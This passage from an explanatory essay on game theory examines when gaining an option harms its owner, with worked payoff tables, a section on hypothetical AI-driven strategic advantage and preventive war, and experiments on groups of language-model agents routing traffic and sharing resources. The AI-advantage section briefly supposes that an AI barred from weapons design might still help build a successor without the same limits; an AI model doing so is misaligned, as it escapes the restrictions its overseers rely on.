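An option used in one market may even have its strategic effect in another. *Multimarket Oligopoly*, a working paper by Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer, shows that a firm's actions in one market can change its marginal costs in a second, and therefore its competitors' strategies there. For example, a firm that finds a profitable new use for its factory may have less capacity left for its old customers. If its rivals respond by expanding, the firm could lose more in the old market than it gains in the new one.

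### When extra options are safe

Gaining options never lowers the payoff a player can guarantee, or the payoff from publicly committing to a plan first. As with the lone diner, every old plan is still available. Each old plan has the same worst case as before, and an opponent who sees the player commit to it responds the same way.

Leonardos and Melolidakis combine these observations with Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir's earlier result that a player's equilibrium payoffs always lie between the two. Here are all three payoffs for the incumbent and the seller.

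| | Guaranteed | Equilibrium | Committing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent who can only fight | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Incumbent who can also tolerate entry | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Seller who can only deliver | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Seller who can also cheat | 1 | 1 | 3.67 |

In both games, the new option either raises the limits or leaves them unchanged, but the equilibrium payoff drops from the top of the range to the bottom.

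The 3.67 assumes that the seller can commit to a lottery that makes her deliver with a probability just above one third. The buyer then expects slightly more than 1 from paying, so he pays, and she gets about (1/3) × 3 + (2/3) × 4. For a seller with this much power to commit, being able to cheat is an advantage, although the buyer gains almost nothing from the trade.

In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, a player's guaranteed payoff equals her payoff from committing first. Her equilibrium payoff lies between the two, so an extra option can't lower it either, and commitment-driven harm is impossible. Leonardos and Melolidakis prove the same for a broader class of games, roughly those in which a player who raises her own payoff by changing her action never raises her opponent's too.

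Both of the worked games fall outside this class. The buyer and seller both gain when the buyer stops refusing and pays a seller who delivers, and the incumbent and challenger both gain when the incumbent stops fighting a challenger who has entered. Haggling over the house isn't pure conflict either, because both sides lose if there is no sale. So an option can hurt its owner in this way only if the two sides have some interest in common.

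This result covers only a player's own options. A rival's new options can lower the payoff a player can guarantee, even in a zero-sum game.

### Giving up some options and keeping others

*Bilateral Commitment* (Bade, Haeringer and Renou, 2006) lets two players decide which options to keep, whereas the players' options have so far been fixed. Each player's action is a number, such as an output or a tax rate. Both players first announce, at the same time, the range they will restrict themselves to, and then each chooses an action within their own range.

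Every pure-strategy Nash equilibrium of the original game is still possible, since each player can commit to its equilibrium action, and so are the outcomes in which one player leads and the other follows. In the example with two firms, firm 1 can get its 450 by giving up all outputs below 30 while firm 2 stays flexible. Firm 1 would then like to cut back to 22.5 but can't. Bade and colleagues prove that whenever self-restriction leads to a new outcome, at least one player ends up at the edge of the range it kept, as firm 1 does here.

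The idea also applies to tax competition, where countries undercut one another to attract business. In a simple model, two countries can reduce this undercutting by restricting their own tax rates, without an outside authority to enforce a treaty. But these restrictions almost never lead to an efficient outcome, meaning one where neither country could do better without the other doing worse. Spreading the commitments over several rounds doesn't change which outcomes are possible.

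Renou (2009), in *Commitment games*, reaches a more hopeful result for games that players repeat a fixed number of times, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the two prisoners from the beginning play three rounds. By backward reasoning they confess in every round and get 6 each. Now let each of them first publicly give up every plan except two:

- confess in every round
- refuse until the partner confesses, and confess from then on

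If both prisoners follow the plan that starts with refusing to confess, each gets 9. A prisoner who switched to confessing every round would get 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, so neither wants to switch. He would get 10 by waiting until the last round to confess, but both have given up that plan. A prisoner who declines to restrict himself faces a partner who confesses every round, so he gets at most 6.

This works because each prisoner gives up the temptation but keeps the threat. In a single round that isn't possible, since confessing is both.

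An option to restrict oneself can help even if nobody uses it. Myerson describes a game in which two people can be friendly or aggressive. They get 50 each if both are friendly and 20 each if both are aggressive. If only one is friendly, that person gets 0 and the other gets 40. It is an equilibrium for both to be friendly and also for both to be aggressive, so people who expect aggression can get stuck with 20 each.

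Dutta and Ishii (2013), in *Coordinating by Not Committing*, add a stage in which players can give up actions at a small cost, or give up the right to do so. They prove that the friendly outcome is then the only one left in games of this kind, provided players don't randomise over their commitments. A player who expected to get 20 could publicly give up aggression. The other player would then prefer to be friendly, getting 50 rather than 40, and the first would get 50 minus the small cost. Since both players know this, neither has to do it. The unused option to commit therefore helps them, unlike the seller's unused option to cheat, which ruins a trade.

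These results assume that players can choose freely what to give up. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2024) shows that a player with less choice over what to give up can do worse than one who cannot commit. In one example, a firm must publicly restrict its output either to a middle range, from 1/8 to 1/3, or to everything outside that range. If it could not commit, it would produce 5/11 and earn about 0.124.

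If the leader keeps the outer range, there are two equilibria. In the first it produces 5/11 as before, and in the second it produces 1/8 and earns about 0.024. If both firms expect the second, the leader is better off choosing the middle range, where it produces 1/3 and earns about 0.081. That is a third less than it would earn if it could decline to commit.

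## How can one tell which of the two harms is at work?

Suppose two firms gain the same new option, both use it, and both end up worse off. Each firm may have lost because its rival used the option, or because its rival expected it to use the option. The firms' payoffs and behaviour can look identical in the two cases. To tell the two cases apart, we need to know what would have happened if only one firm had gained the option.

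### Comparing four games

The method below is new and requires only equilibrium payoffs. One agent and everyone it deals with, called "the others", play one of four games, depending on who has the option. The agent has an equilibrium payoff v in each game.

| | Others lack the option | Others have the option |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent lacks the option** | v(none) | v(others) |
| **Agent has the option** | v(own) | v(all) |

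Three effects follow from these payoffs:

- The own-option effect is v(own) − v(none), the change in the agent's payoff when it alone gains the option.
- The others'-option effect is v(others) − v(none), the change when only the others gain it.
- The interaction effect is v(all) − v(own) − v(others) + v(none), the part of the change that appears only when both sides have the option.

The two effects add up to the total change, v(all) − v(none). When only one side has the extra option, there are only two games to compare. In the trading example, the buyer had no way to cheat, so the seller's whole loss of 2 was an own-option effect.

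Knowing who has an option isn't enough to tell whether it will help or hurt an agent, so we have to work out the effects for each game. Leonardos and Melolidakis note that a player's equilibrium payoffs have no fixed relation to the number of strategies that either side has. The challenger in the entry game, for instance, gained from the incumbent's option to tolerate it. Pei's *When does restricting your opponent's freedom hurt you?* (2016) studies a player who can remove some of her opponent's actions before the game begins. If there is a limit on how many she can remove, she may do best to remove none.

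### One matrix, two mechanisms

Suppose two players can each wait or strike, where a strike could be a military attack, a price cut or a lawsuit. A player without the option to strike can only wait.

| | Player 2 waits | Player 2 strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 waits** | 4, 4 | 0, x |
| **Player 1 strikes** | x, 0 | 1, 1 |

If x = 5, this is a prisoner's dilemma. When only player 1 can strike, it does so and gets 5 instead of 4, so its own option raises its payoff by 1. When only player 2 can strike, player 1 gets 0, so its rival's option lowers its payoff by 4. When both can strike, both do, because striking gives each a higher payoff whatever the other does, and each gets 1. The two effects add up to the total loss of 3, so the interaction effect is zero. If player 1 then disarms alone, its payoff drops from 1 to 0.

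Now let x = 3. If only one player can strike, that player prefers to wait, since waiting gets 4 and striking gets 3, so neither player's option changes the outcome by itself. When both players can strike, both waiting is still an equilibrium, but so is both striking, because a player who expects a strike gets 1 by striking and 0 by waiting. The loss of 3 therefore appears only if both have the option and both expect a strike, so it is entirely an interaction effect. If player 1 visibly disarms, player 2 no longer expects a strike and prefers to wait, so player 1 gets 4 again.

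Only x has changed. When x is above 4, the payoff from peace, each player strikes because it gains by striking. When x is below 4, a player strikes only if it is afraid enough that the other will.

How much fear that takes depends on x. If player 1 thinks player 2 will wait with probability p, it expects 4p from waiting and xp + (1 − p) from striking, so waiting is better if p is greater than 1/(5 − x). For waiting to be better, player 1 has to be more than 50% confident that player 2 will wait when x = 3, and more than about 91% confident when x = 3.9.

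A small risk of a strike can therefore make a strike certain. Suppose x is 3.9 and one player in ten is known to strike no matter what. Player 1 can then be at most 90% confident that player 2 will wait, which isn't enough, so the peaceable players strike too. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, analysed this kind of "multiplier", in which each side's fear increases the other's, and asked whether it could trap two rational players who understand their predicament. In this example it does. Disarming unilaterally would still raise player 1's expected payoff from 1 to 3.6, because nine rivals in ten would then wait.

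A negative interaction effect doesn't always mean that the harm comes from lost commitment, as the bridge example shows. The table treats a driver's travel cost as a negative payoff.

| Case | None | Own | Others | All | Own-option effect | Others'-option effect | Interaction effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike, x = 5 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | +1 | −4 | 0 |
| Strike, x = 3, both expect a strike | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
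| One driver and the bridge | −300 | −190 | −390 | −360 | +110 | −90 | −80 |

The driver's interaction effect is negative because crowding reduces her pass's saving from 110 to 30. But the pass still helps her, so she wouldn't want to give it up.

### Three quick tests

The most informative test is whether the agent would gain by giving up the option alone. That gain is v(others) − v(all), which is also part of the agent's total loss:

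v(none) − v(all) = [v(none) − v(others)] + [v(others) − v(all)]

The first bracket is the loss the agent would suffer even without the option, and the second is what it could recover by giving the option up. If the second is positive, the agent's own option is hurting it. The brackets are 4 and −1 when x = 5, 0 and 3 when x = 3, and 90 and −30 for the driver.

Both brackets can be positive. Suppose a single capability lets two firms strike in two separate markets, one with x = 5 and one with x = 3, and both firms expect strikes in each. Each firm's total payoff was 8 before either had the capability and is 2 now that both do. If only one firm gives up the capability, it gets 0 in the first market and 4 in the second, recovering 2 of the 6 it lost. The other 4 depends on its rival. The firm would do better to renounce strikes in the second market only, which would give it 5.

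Another test is whether the agent would still lose if nobody knew it had the option. With x = 5, player 2 strikes even if it thinks player 1 is unarmed, so secrecy doesn't help player 1. With x = 3, player 2 would see no threat and wait, so player 1 would keep its 4.

The quickest test is whether the option hurts its owner even when nobody uses it. If it does, the harm must be commitment-driven, because externality-driven harm requires use. But use doesn't prove that the harm is externality-driven, since both players strike when x = 3 and the incumbent tolerates the challenger.

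| Case | Payoff before the option | Payoff with the option | After giving it up alone | If it is secret | Does anyone use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike, x = 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Strike, x = 3, both expect a strike | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Seller who can cheat | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | No |
| Incumbent who can tolerate entry | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Yes |

All three tests apply to one agent at a time, and the results can differ between agents in the same game. Suppose player 1 gets 3 from striking a waiting rival, while player 2 gets 5. Player 2 strikes whatever it expects player 1 to do, player 1 strikes back, and each gets 1. If player 1 alone disarms, player 2 still strikes and player 1 gets 0. But if player 2, the more aggressive player, alone disarms, player 1 prefers peace and player 2's payoff rises from 1 to 4.

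The removal test can also mislead if others don't believe that the agent has given up its option. The agent might then wrongly conclude that the option was never the problem.

### A state with a new AI capability

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss a very high-stakes case in which the option is hypothetical. The United States might develop AI that outperforms humans at most or all cognitive tasks well before other countries do. Some people think this would give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could dominate other countries in every form of power indefinitely. A rival that fears for its survival might start a war to prevent this, even at the risk of nuclear escalation.

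A simplified version of the model, with numbers made up for this example, shows how the option could hurt a state that would never use it. Peace is worth 0 to each side, and each side loses 2 in a preventive war. If the leading state uses its advantage against the rival, the rival loses 10. An aggressive leading state would gain 6 from doing this, while a restrained one would gain nothing and so refrains.

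The rival can't tell which kind of leader it faces. It attacks if it thinks the chance of losing 10 is above 20%, because its expected loss from waiting is then more than 2. A restrained leader then loses 2 because of something it never intended to do. It would have lost nothing if it had kept the capability secret or convincingly given it up. By all three tests, its loss is commitment-driven.

A rival's belief that the leader will get the option is enough to create the danger, even if the leader never gets it. Patell and Guest stress that a decisive advantage may be technically impossible, but that the danger would remain if rivals thought it was possible. Rivals may also misjudge who controls the technology. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers consistently linked Google DeepMind's capabilities to American state power.

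In this model, a restrained leader can't solve the problem by paying to show that it is restrained. It would pay up to 2 to avoid the war, but an aggressive leader would pay up to 8, since it would avoid losing 2 and later gain 6. An aggressive leader would therefore make any payment that a restrained leader would, so the rival learns nothing from it. Patell and Guest prove that this holds generally in their model for costs that the leader pays whatever it does later.

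A penalty for breaking a promise is more useful, because it changes what the leader will want to do. In the example, the penalty would have to be at least 6. Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary reputational damage would be large enough, and a sum that looks enormous today might seem trivial to a country that AI has made far richer. A government that is sincerely restrained now may also change its mind, or lose power to one that isn't.

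They also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would make the attack very difficult or impossible. Such a guarantee removes the option unilaterally, and it would reassure rivals completely if they were confident in it. But rivals would have to verify that known American AI systems couldn't or wouldn't help with such an attack, and that there were no secret systems. An AI system that can't design weapons might still do research that leads to them, or help build a successor without the same limits.

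Patell and Guest suggest some speculative ways around these problems. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. It could also build weapons that fire only in response to an attack, but rivals would have to be sure that nobody could trick the sensors and that these weapons made up enough of the arsenal.

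Reassurance is more likely to work if the rival is uncertain about more than the leader's intentions. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the leader will get one if so, and a 50% chance that the leader would then use it. The overall chance that the leader uses such an advantage is 12.5%, which is below the 20% at which the rival would attack. Modest reassurance may therefore be enough to prevent a war, even if no available promise would satisfy a rival who was certain of the worst. The whole argument is theoretical, though, and the analysts Patell and Guest cite disagree widely about how likely a preventive war is.

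### How often does losing an option help?

The examples so far don't show how common these harms are. The blog post *How Often Does Taking Away Options Help?* approaches the question by simulating small two-player games with random payoffs between 0 and 1. For each game, its author calculated the Nash equilibria, deleted one of the first player's options, and calculated them again. When a game had several equilibria, the author averaged their payoffs, treating each as equally likely.

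For most game sizes, losing an option helped the player who lost it less than a third of the time, but it helped the other player about half the time. The figures varied with the size of the game, and the player who lost the option was most likely to benefit when both players had many options, for example six each.

Even a figure somewhat below a third is striking, because a lone diner never benefits from a shorter menu. The player was not necessarily worse off in the remaining cases, since the author counted only strict improvements, and deleting an option that nobody would use may change nothing.

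We can't infer from this that nearly a third of real options hurt their owners. Real games have structure that random numbers lack, and people tend to acquire options they expect to benefit from, whereas the simulation's options weren't chosen that way. The post's published results start at three options per player, so they leave out two-by-two games like the strike matrix. When a reader pointed this out, the author promised to add them.

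Averaging equilibria is also a strong assumption. With x = 3, the strike matrix has a third equilibrium in which each player strikes with probability one half and gets 2 on average. Under the simulation's method, the game's value would be (4 + 2 + 1)/3, or about 2.3. Deleting player 1's option to strike raises this to 4, which would count as an improvement for both players. But two players who trust each other would have waited anyway, so the deletion wouldn't help them.

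Finally, the simulation removes an option from only one player, so it roughly measures how often unilateral removal helps. It can't show which of the two harms is more common because it doesn't test joint removal.

### Does the distinction hold up?

Both harms pass through other agents' choices, but they differ in whether those choices depend on what the others believe about the agent's own option. With x = 5, player 2 strikes whatever it believes about player 1, while with x = 3 it strikes only if it thinks player 1 can strike too. The two harms are harder to tell apart in practice, because outsiders rarely know x and see two players striking each other in both cases. The players may not know each other's payoffs either.

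The answer also depends on the baseline. With x = 3, gaining the option to strike doesn't change player 1's payoff if player 2 is unarmed, but lowers it by 3 if player 2 is armed and both then expect a strike. Which figure matters depends on the decision. Player 1 should compare its situation with one in which it alone disarms, while a regulator deciding whether to let both players have the option should compare that situation with one in which neither has it.

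Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, raises a deeper objection to comparisons of this kind. Game theorists had concluded that a player can lose by becoming better informed, even if nobody else's information changes. Neyman argues that they were wrong to compare equilibria of two different games. If both situations are possibilities within one larger game, a player who alone learns more can't be worse off in equilibrium.

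The same idea applies to the seller. Suppose some sellers can cheat and others can't, and the buyer knows only the proportion of each. If fewer than two thirds can cheat, he pays, and sellers who can cheat get 4 while those who can't get 3. If more than two thirds can cheat, he keeps his money and every seller gets 1. Within either market, a seller who can cheat never does worse than one who can't.

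So the seller is hurt because the buyer believes she can cheat, which agrees with the secrecy test. Comparing two different games still makes sense if changing the seller's options also changes what buyers know, as when she publicly signs a binding contract.

Multiple equilibria cause a separate difficulty. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2015), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, note that if a game has several equilibria before or after a change, no well-defined rule picks which pair to compare. They avoid this by studying very small changes, starting from the equilibrium that the players are actually in. Adding a whole new option is usually too big a change for this method.

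We can instead check every equilibrium. With x = 3, the interaction effect is 0, −2 or −3, depending on whether the players wait, randomise or strike. Disarming alone gives player 1 a payoff of 4, a gain of 0, 2 or 3. With x = 5 there is only one equilibrium, and disarming alone lowers player 1's payoff by 1. The removal test therefore gives a clear result in this example, even though the size of the harm is ambiguous.

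At x = 3, as with a seller who gains by cheating, the rival is responding to what it expects the agent to do with its option, and a credible commitment would remove the loss. One could call the x = 3 case a coordination problem, since the players could also avoid the loss without commitments by coming to trust each other. The seller can't avoid hers through assurances alone, because she would still gain by cheating.

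It may also be unclear what counts as an option. Better information gives a player more strategies, because she can make her action depend on what she learns. Gossner (2010), in *Ability and knowledge*, proves a converse. If two games differ only in that some players have more strategies in the second, then there are two games of incomplete information, with the same strategies and payoffs, in which those players are better informed in the second. Having more strategies and having better information are therefore formally equivalent.

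An apparent harm from information can therefore be a harm from extra options, and the same tests apply. Bertschinger and colleagues give the example of a firm that loses by seeing its competitor's output before choosing its own. In the earlier example with two firms, each produces 20 and earns 400 if they choose their output at the same time. If firm 2 can see firm 1's output first, firm 1 produces 30 as before, and firm 2's profit drops to 225.

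Firm 2 could still produce 20 whatever it sees. It has also gained new strategies, such as producing 20 if firm 1 produces 20 and 15 if firm 1 produces 30. Firm 1 expects firm 2 to adapt and takes advantage of this. If firm 1 didn't know that firm 2 could see its output, it would still produce 20, and firm 2 would earn 400. Firm 2 would also earn 400 if it could prove that it wasn't going to look.

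## Do AI agents hurt one another by using the options they are given?

An AI agent is an AI system, today usually built on a large language model, that chooses actions on someone's behalf. To measure how much a new option harms a group of these agents, an experimenter has to run the same game with and without it, and few have done this. Most experiments on AI agents and shared resources keep the options fixed and change something else, such as what the agents know or how many there are. These experiments can still show why a group does badly, and the reason is often something other than the options.

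### The bridge with language models as drivers

The most direct test uses the network in which a free bridge raises the equilibrium cost for 18 drivers from 300 to 360. Goodyear and colleagues replaced the drivers with 18 copies of GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024. Each copy was instructed in its prompt to maximise its own payoff, and the copies played 40 rounds, either with the bridge or without it.

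GPT-4o has no memory of earlier rounds, so every prompt has to include the history of the game. The researchers wrote this history in eight ways by varying three things. It was a full transcript or a summary, it covered everyone's choices or only the agent's own, and it reported the agent's payoffs or its regrets. Regret is how much more the agent would have earned in a round on the best route. The table shows the average number of agents on the bridge, out of 18.

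| What the history contains | Full transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's choices, own payoffs | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Own choices, own payoffs | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Everyone's choices, own regrets | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Own choices, own regrets | 17.5 | 17.7 |

Human participants averaged 14.8 on the same network, and two standard learning algorithms averaged just under 14. The same language model therefore used the bridge either far less or somewhat more than people did, depending on how its prompt described the past.

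The agents that came closest to equilibrium did worst with the bridge. With 17.7 of them crossing, the average cost works out to about 357. Summaries also improved their play on the network without a bridge. About 40% of the agents then took the less crowded road, where a perfect split would be 50%, which puts the average cost near 304. These agents played both games well, and the bridge raised their average cost by about 50, not far from the 60 that theory predicts.

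Agents with full transcripts did badly even without the bridge. Only about 15% of them took the less crowded road, which implies an average cost of about 344, nearly as high as when everyone uses the bridge. But an agent on the crowded road had a cost of about 363 and could have reduced it to about 247 by switching roads. When everyone used the bridge, an agent who switched away from it while the others stayed would have raised its own cost.

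This suggests sorting the other experiments by whether agents could have gained by changing only their own choices. If none could, the loss comes from self-interested use of the options. If many could, the agents failed to coordinate and might have done just as badly with fewer options.

The low figure of 4.7 mostly reflects poor coordination. It happens to be close to the four crossings that would minimize total cost, but the number of agents on each of the two old routes varied widely, which raises costs. Goodyear and colleagues read the agents' reasoning and report, as anecdotal observations, that some agents predicted where the others would go and then chose the same route anyway.

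Showing agents their regrets also gives them a strong hint. The bridge is never worse than the old routes, so an agent that stayed off it kept seeing how much it had missed. We shouldn't conclude that GPT-4o would learn to take the bridge as reliably from its payoffs alone.

The experiment covers one model and one type of network. Goodyear and colleagues call for tests with newer models, but nobody seems to have published a repeat with 2026 models. Since the bridge is the best choice whatever the others do, better reasoners should find it sooner and lose more. However, a newer model might reason that identical copies will choose as it does, and try to coordinate on something better.

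### Learning algorithms that avoid the trap

Simpler learners sometimes escape the bad equilibrium. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (Carissimo, Nagler and Nax, 2025) simulates 100 learners on a Braess network, where everyone's travel time is 2 if all take the shortcut and 1.5 if they split evenly between the old routes. Each Q-learner keeps an estimate of the travel time on each route. It takes the route with the lowest estimate, except that 1% of the time it chooses at random. It then moves its estimate for that route part of the way towards the travel time it just had, and the learning rate determines how far.

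These learners often never settled. Costs fell suddenly towards 1.5, rose slowly towards 2 as learners returned to the shortcut, and then fell again. The cycles occurred because each learner updated only its estimate for the route it had just taken, so its estimates for the other routes were out of date. Average costs were lowest at learning rates of about 0.6 to 0.8. When learners also received feedback on the other routes and updated all three estimates equally fast, the cycles disappeared and the learners settled on the shortcut. Having less information kept this group's costs lower, much as it delayed the losses of the less-informed students in the laboratory.

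This protection is fragile because it depends on the learning rates that designers choose. If everyone else uses 0.6, a designer does better by setting their own learner to about 0.01. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that when all designers choose in their own interest, they end up with little or no improvement on the bad equilibrium. Choosing learning rates creates the same conflict as choosing routes, because the settings that are best for the group are not the best choice for any one designer.

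Routers can avoid the trap more reliably if they don't compete. In *A Multi-Agent, Policy-Gradient approach to Network Routing*, Tao, Baxter and Weaver (2025) trained simulated routers on Braess's original example with six units of traffic. The paper's references suggest that it was written around 2001. The new path, which makes everyone worse off in equilibrium at that level of traffic, was open throughout, but the routers learned not to use it and split the traffic between the old paths. They all received the same reward, based on the travel time of all the traffic, so no router could gain at another's expense. The result shows that an open shortcut does no harm when the agents choosing routes are rewarded according to everyone's travel time, but the experiment didn't test selfish routers.

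*Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026) varies the routes available to commuters. Adding a zero-delay link to a Braess network with two starting points and 100 commuters at each raises the calculated total delay at equilibrium from 300 to 400. This one-third increase is the theoretical maximum when delays are linear. In a simplified model of the Amsterdam metro, however, a new line lowers the equilibrium total from 9,700 to 7,349, and a further planned line lowers it to 6,648. In simulations of learning, commuters who adapt quickly can take most of the benefit of a new route before the others catch up. Slow learners can therefore be worse off, at least for a while, even when the average result is good.

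### When selfishness pays

Self-interest does more damage in some games where agents decide whether to contribute or hold back. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three language models to write strategies for 20-round games. In half of the prompts they asked for strategies that served the group, and in the other half for selfish ones. The models then turned their strategies into code, so that hundreds of agents could play without querying a model for every move.

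There were three games:

- In the public goods game, an agent can keep one unit or contribute it. Contributions double in value, and the whole group shares the result equally.
- In the collective risk game, everyone gains 2 if at least half of the group gives up 1.
- In the common resource game, agents can harvest a shared stock gently or intensively, and heavy harvesting leaves less of it to grow back.

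In a simulation, 512 users tended to copy the model and attitude of others who earned more. After up to 2,000 rounds of copying, selfish attitudes dominated in groups of 64.

Every agent could always choose either action, so the experiment doesn't vary the options. We can still compare what the groups earned with what they would have earned if free-riding and intensive harvesting had been impossible. The table shows this comparison on a scale from 0%, the lowest total payoff a game allows, to 100%, the highest. We calculated the "without" column, and the other results come from Willis and colleagues.

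| Game | Without the selfish action | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 100% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 71–75% | 57% | 23% |
| Common resource | 95% | 91% | 15% |

Being able to act selfishly led to losses of between about 50 and 96 percentage points in groups of 64, and at most 35 in groups of four.

As with the bridge, the loss in the public goods game comes from agents using the option to free-ride out of self-interest. In a group of 64, an agent that contributes one unit gets 1/32 of a unit back, so within any single round it does better to keep the unit whatever the others do.

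The collective risk game is harder to classify because part of the loss in groups of 64 was a failure to coordinate. The game has an equilibrium in which nobody contributes, since one agent can't reach the threshold alone and would only waste its unit. But it is a better equilibrium for exactly half of the group to contribute, because each contributor then knows that everyone's gain depends on its unit. Groups of 64 ended up in the worse equilibrium, scoring about as much as they would have if nobody had contributed.

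Willis and colleagues present these results as showing where imitation tends to lead, not as a forecast. The agents were anonymous and couldn't talk to one another, and half of the prompts asked for selfishness from the start. The results also varied by model. With Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's strategies, even entirely selfish groups did fairly well in the public goods game, whereas with GPT-5.4 Mini's, mostly selfish groups came close to the lowest possible payoff.

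### Crowding that helps nobody

In several other experiments, the agents would have done better by pursuing their own interests more carefully. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 50 agents a choice between two identical roads. All the agents ran on the same small GPT model, without extended reasoning. A road takes 20 to 100 minutes, depending on the share of drivers who use it, so an even split gives everyone a 60-minute journey.

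The researchers kept the two roads the same and varied only a daily message to the agents driving on them. When the message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, journeys averaged 64 minutes. When the researchers added a warning that many drivers would probably switch to that road and crowd it, journeys averaged 95 minutes, because about 96% of the agents stayed on the other road to avoid the predicted crowd.

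With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, a driver on the crowded road needs 95 minutes but could cut that to 26 by switching if no one else did, so this split is far from an equilibrium. The agents saw their own slow journeys in every prompt, yet the crowding persisted for all 100 rounds of the longest runs. Closing the quieter road would have made almost no difference to the average journey time, so having too many options doesn't explain the harm.

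The agents' similarity seems to be the cause. Ezaki and colleagues gave the same warning to groups of 20 people, whose journeys averaged about 62 minutes. Some people habitually followed it and others did not, which kept the roads balanced. The GPT agents reacted almost identically, so the warning moved nearly all of them in the same direction. Warning only about a quarter of the agents, and giving the rest yesterday's travel times, reduced congestion compared with giving everyone the travel times.

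The agents' mistake hurt the agents themselves, and people who shared the roads with them also learned to take advantage of it. In groups of 15 agents and five people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44.

The size of the effect depends on the model. The warning added only about three minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and five for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Newer models and more reasoning don't reliably solve the problem. Turning on reasoning in the original GPT model cut the average journey under the warning from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning level, crowded one road even without the warning, and its journeys averaged 92 minutes.

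Identical agents have difficulty splitting evenly because some have to choose differently from the rest. They could choose at random, but *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) notes that language models have trouble randomising reliably without additional help. In the two-road game, agents that flipped fair coins would average about 61 minutes, less than the GPT agents averaged with any of the messages.

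Coin flips were also hard to beat in a study of scarce capacity. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven agents competed for a resource with room for between one and six of them. The agents ran on language models small enough to fit on a device such as a car or a hospital monitor. In each round, every agent either tried to use the resource or held back, and the system overloaded if too many tried.

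Johnson compared several levels of sophistication. At the highest level, the agents used different models, adjusted their behaviour to past results and formed groups with similar agents. They overloaded the system more often than agents deciding by coin flip would when there was room for fewer than about half of them, and less often when there was more room. With room for only one agent, the most sophisticated population overloaded the system 91.5% of the time. Seven agents that each had a one in seven chance of trying would overload it about 26% of the time.

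The agents typically sorted themselves into two opposing blocs of three, with one agent in neither. A bloc of three that moves together overloads a resource with one or two places, but not one with four. But when places were scarce, forming groups reduced overload by about 12 percentage points compared with agents that adapted separately, because it kept even larger groups from moving together.

We should be careful about concluding from this that intelligence is harmful. The coin flippers' results were calculated rather than obtained by running real models, and their odds already match average demand to capacity. The scoring is also unusual, because an agent that holds back gains a point when the system overloads and loses one when it doesn't. If there is only one place, at least six of the seven agents lose a point in any round without an overload. Overload harms whoever depends on the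 system, but most of the agents may score better when it happens. Johnson also reports that larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did worse in the same game than the small ones.

### Capacity that agents leave unused

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, found that agents left added capacity unused, which is evidence against the view that the main danger is agents seizing every new option. Sixteen agents each had one job to finish before a deadline and could send it to server A or server B. Server B could handle two jobs per round. Server A was down at first and then recovered, with room for six, but the status report was two rounds out of date and still listed it as unavailable.

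In one test, the researchers scripted the early rounds so that everyone used B, then let the remaining 12 agents choose. When the instructions didn't explain that A might recover, no agent tried it in 1,152 decisions. With a 69-word explanation and a detailed status report, GPT-6 Luna chose A 58% of the time and Claude Haiku 5.5 chose it 99% of the time. The servers were the same in every condition, so the experiment varies what agents know about an option rather than whether they have it.

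In another test, the agents had the opposite problem. Nine jobs remained with one round to go, and the agents learned that server A had just completed a job. Every Claude Haiku agent chose A, so six jobs got done and server B stood idle, although the two servers could have finished eight. As on the two roads, this wasn't an equilibrium, because an agent that expects eight others at A has a two-in-three chance of success there but is certain to succeed at B.

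All five models tested left capacity unused. Four finished about six of the eight possible jobs on average, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite finished 4.9 because it sent too many jobs to the smaller server. Agents choosing independently at random, using the best possible probabilities, would average 7.4.

Good news about an option can make a group worse off. When A could handle only three jobs, telling GPT-6 Luna agents about its recovery reduced the number of finished jobs from 4.7 to 3.75. Nearly all of the agents used A after learning that it had recovered, but each would have done better by choosing B while the others crowded A, so this was not externality-driven harm. When A had room for six jobs, crowding there did not hurt the group if only six jobs remained or if there was a second round, since A could then handle every job before the deadline.

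The most successful remedy left the options unchanged and added an unexplained random number to each agent's prompt. When the numbers differed within a group, GPT-6.1 Sol finished 7.25 jobs instead of 6, and Gemini finished 7.25 instead of about 5. When every agent in a group got the same number, Sol finished only 5.1. The numbers barely affected Claude Haiku and GPT-6 Luna, which kept choosing A.

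### One agent for each user

Agents that work for different users can also do worse than a single agent that works for all of them. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared the two arrangements in 77 scenarios with up to five models. The users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for adding code to a project. The arrangements differ in who makes the decisions, but the actions available to the group are broadly the same.

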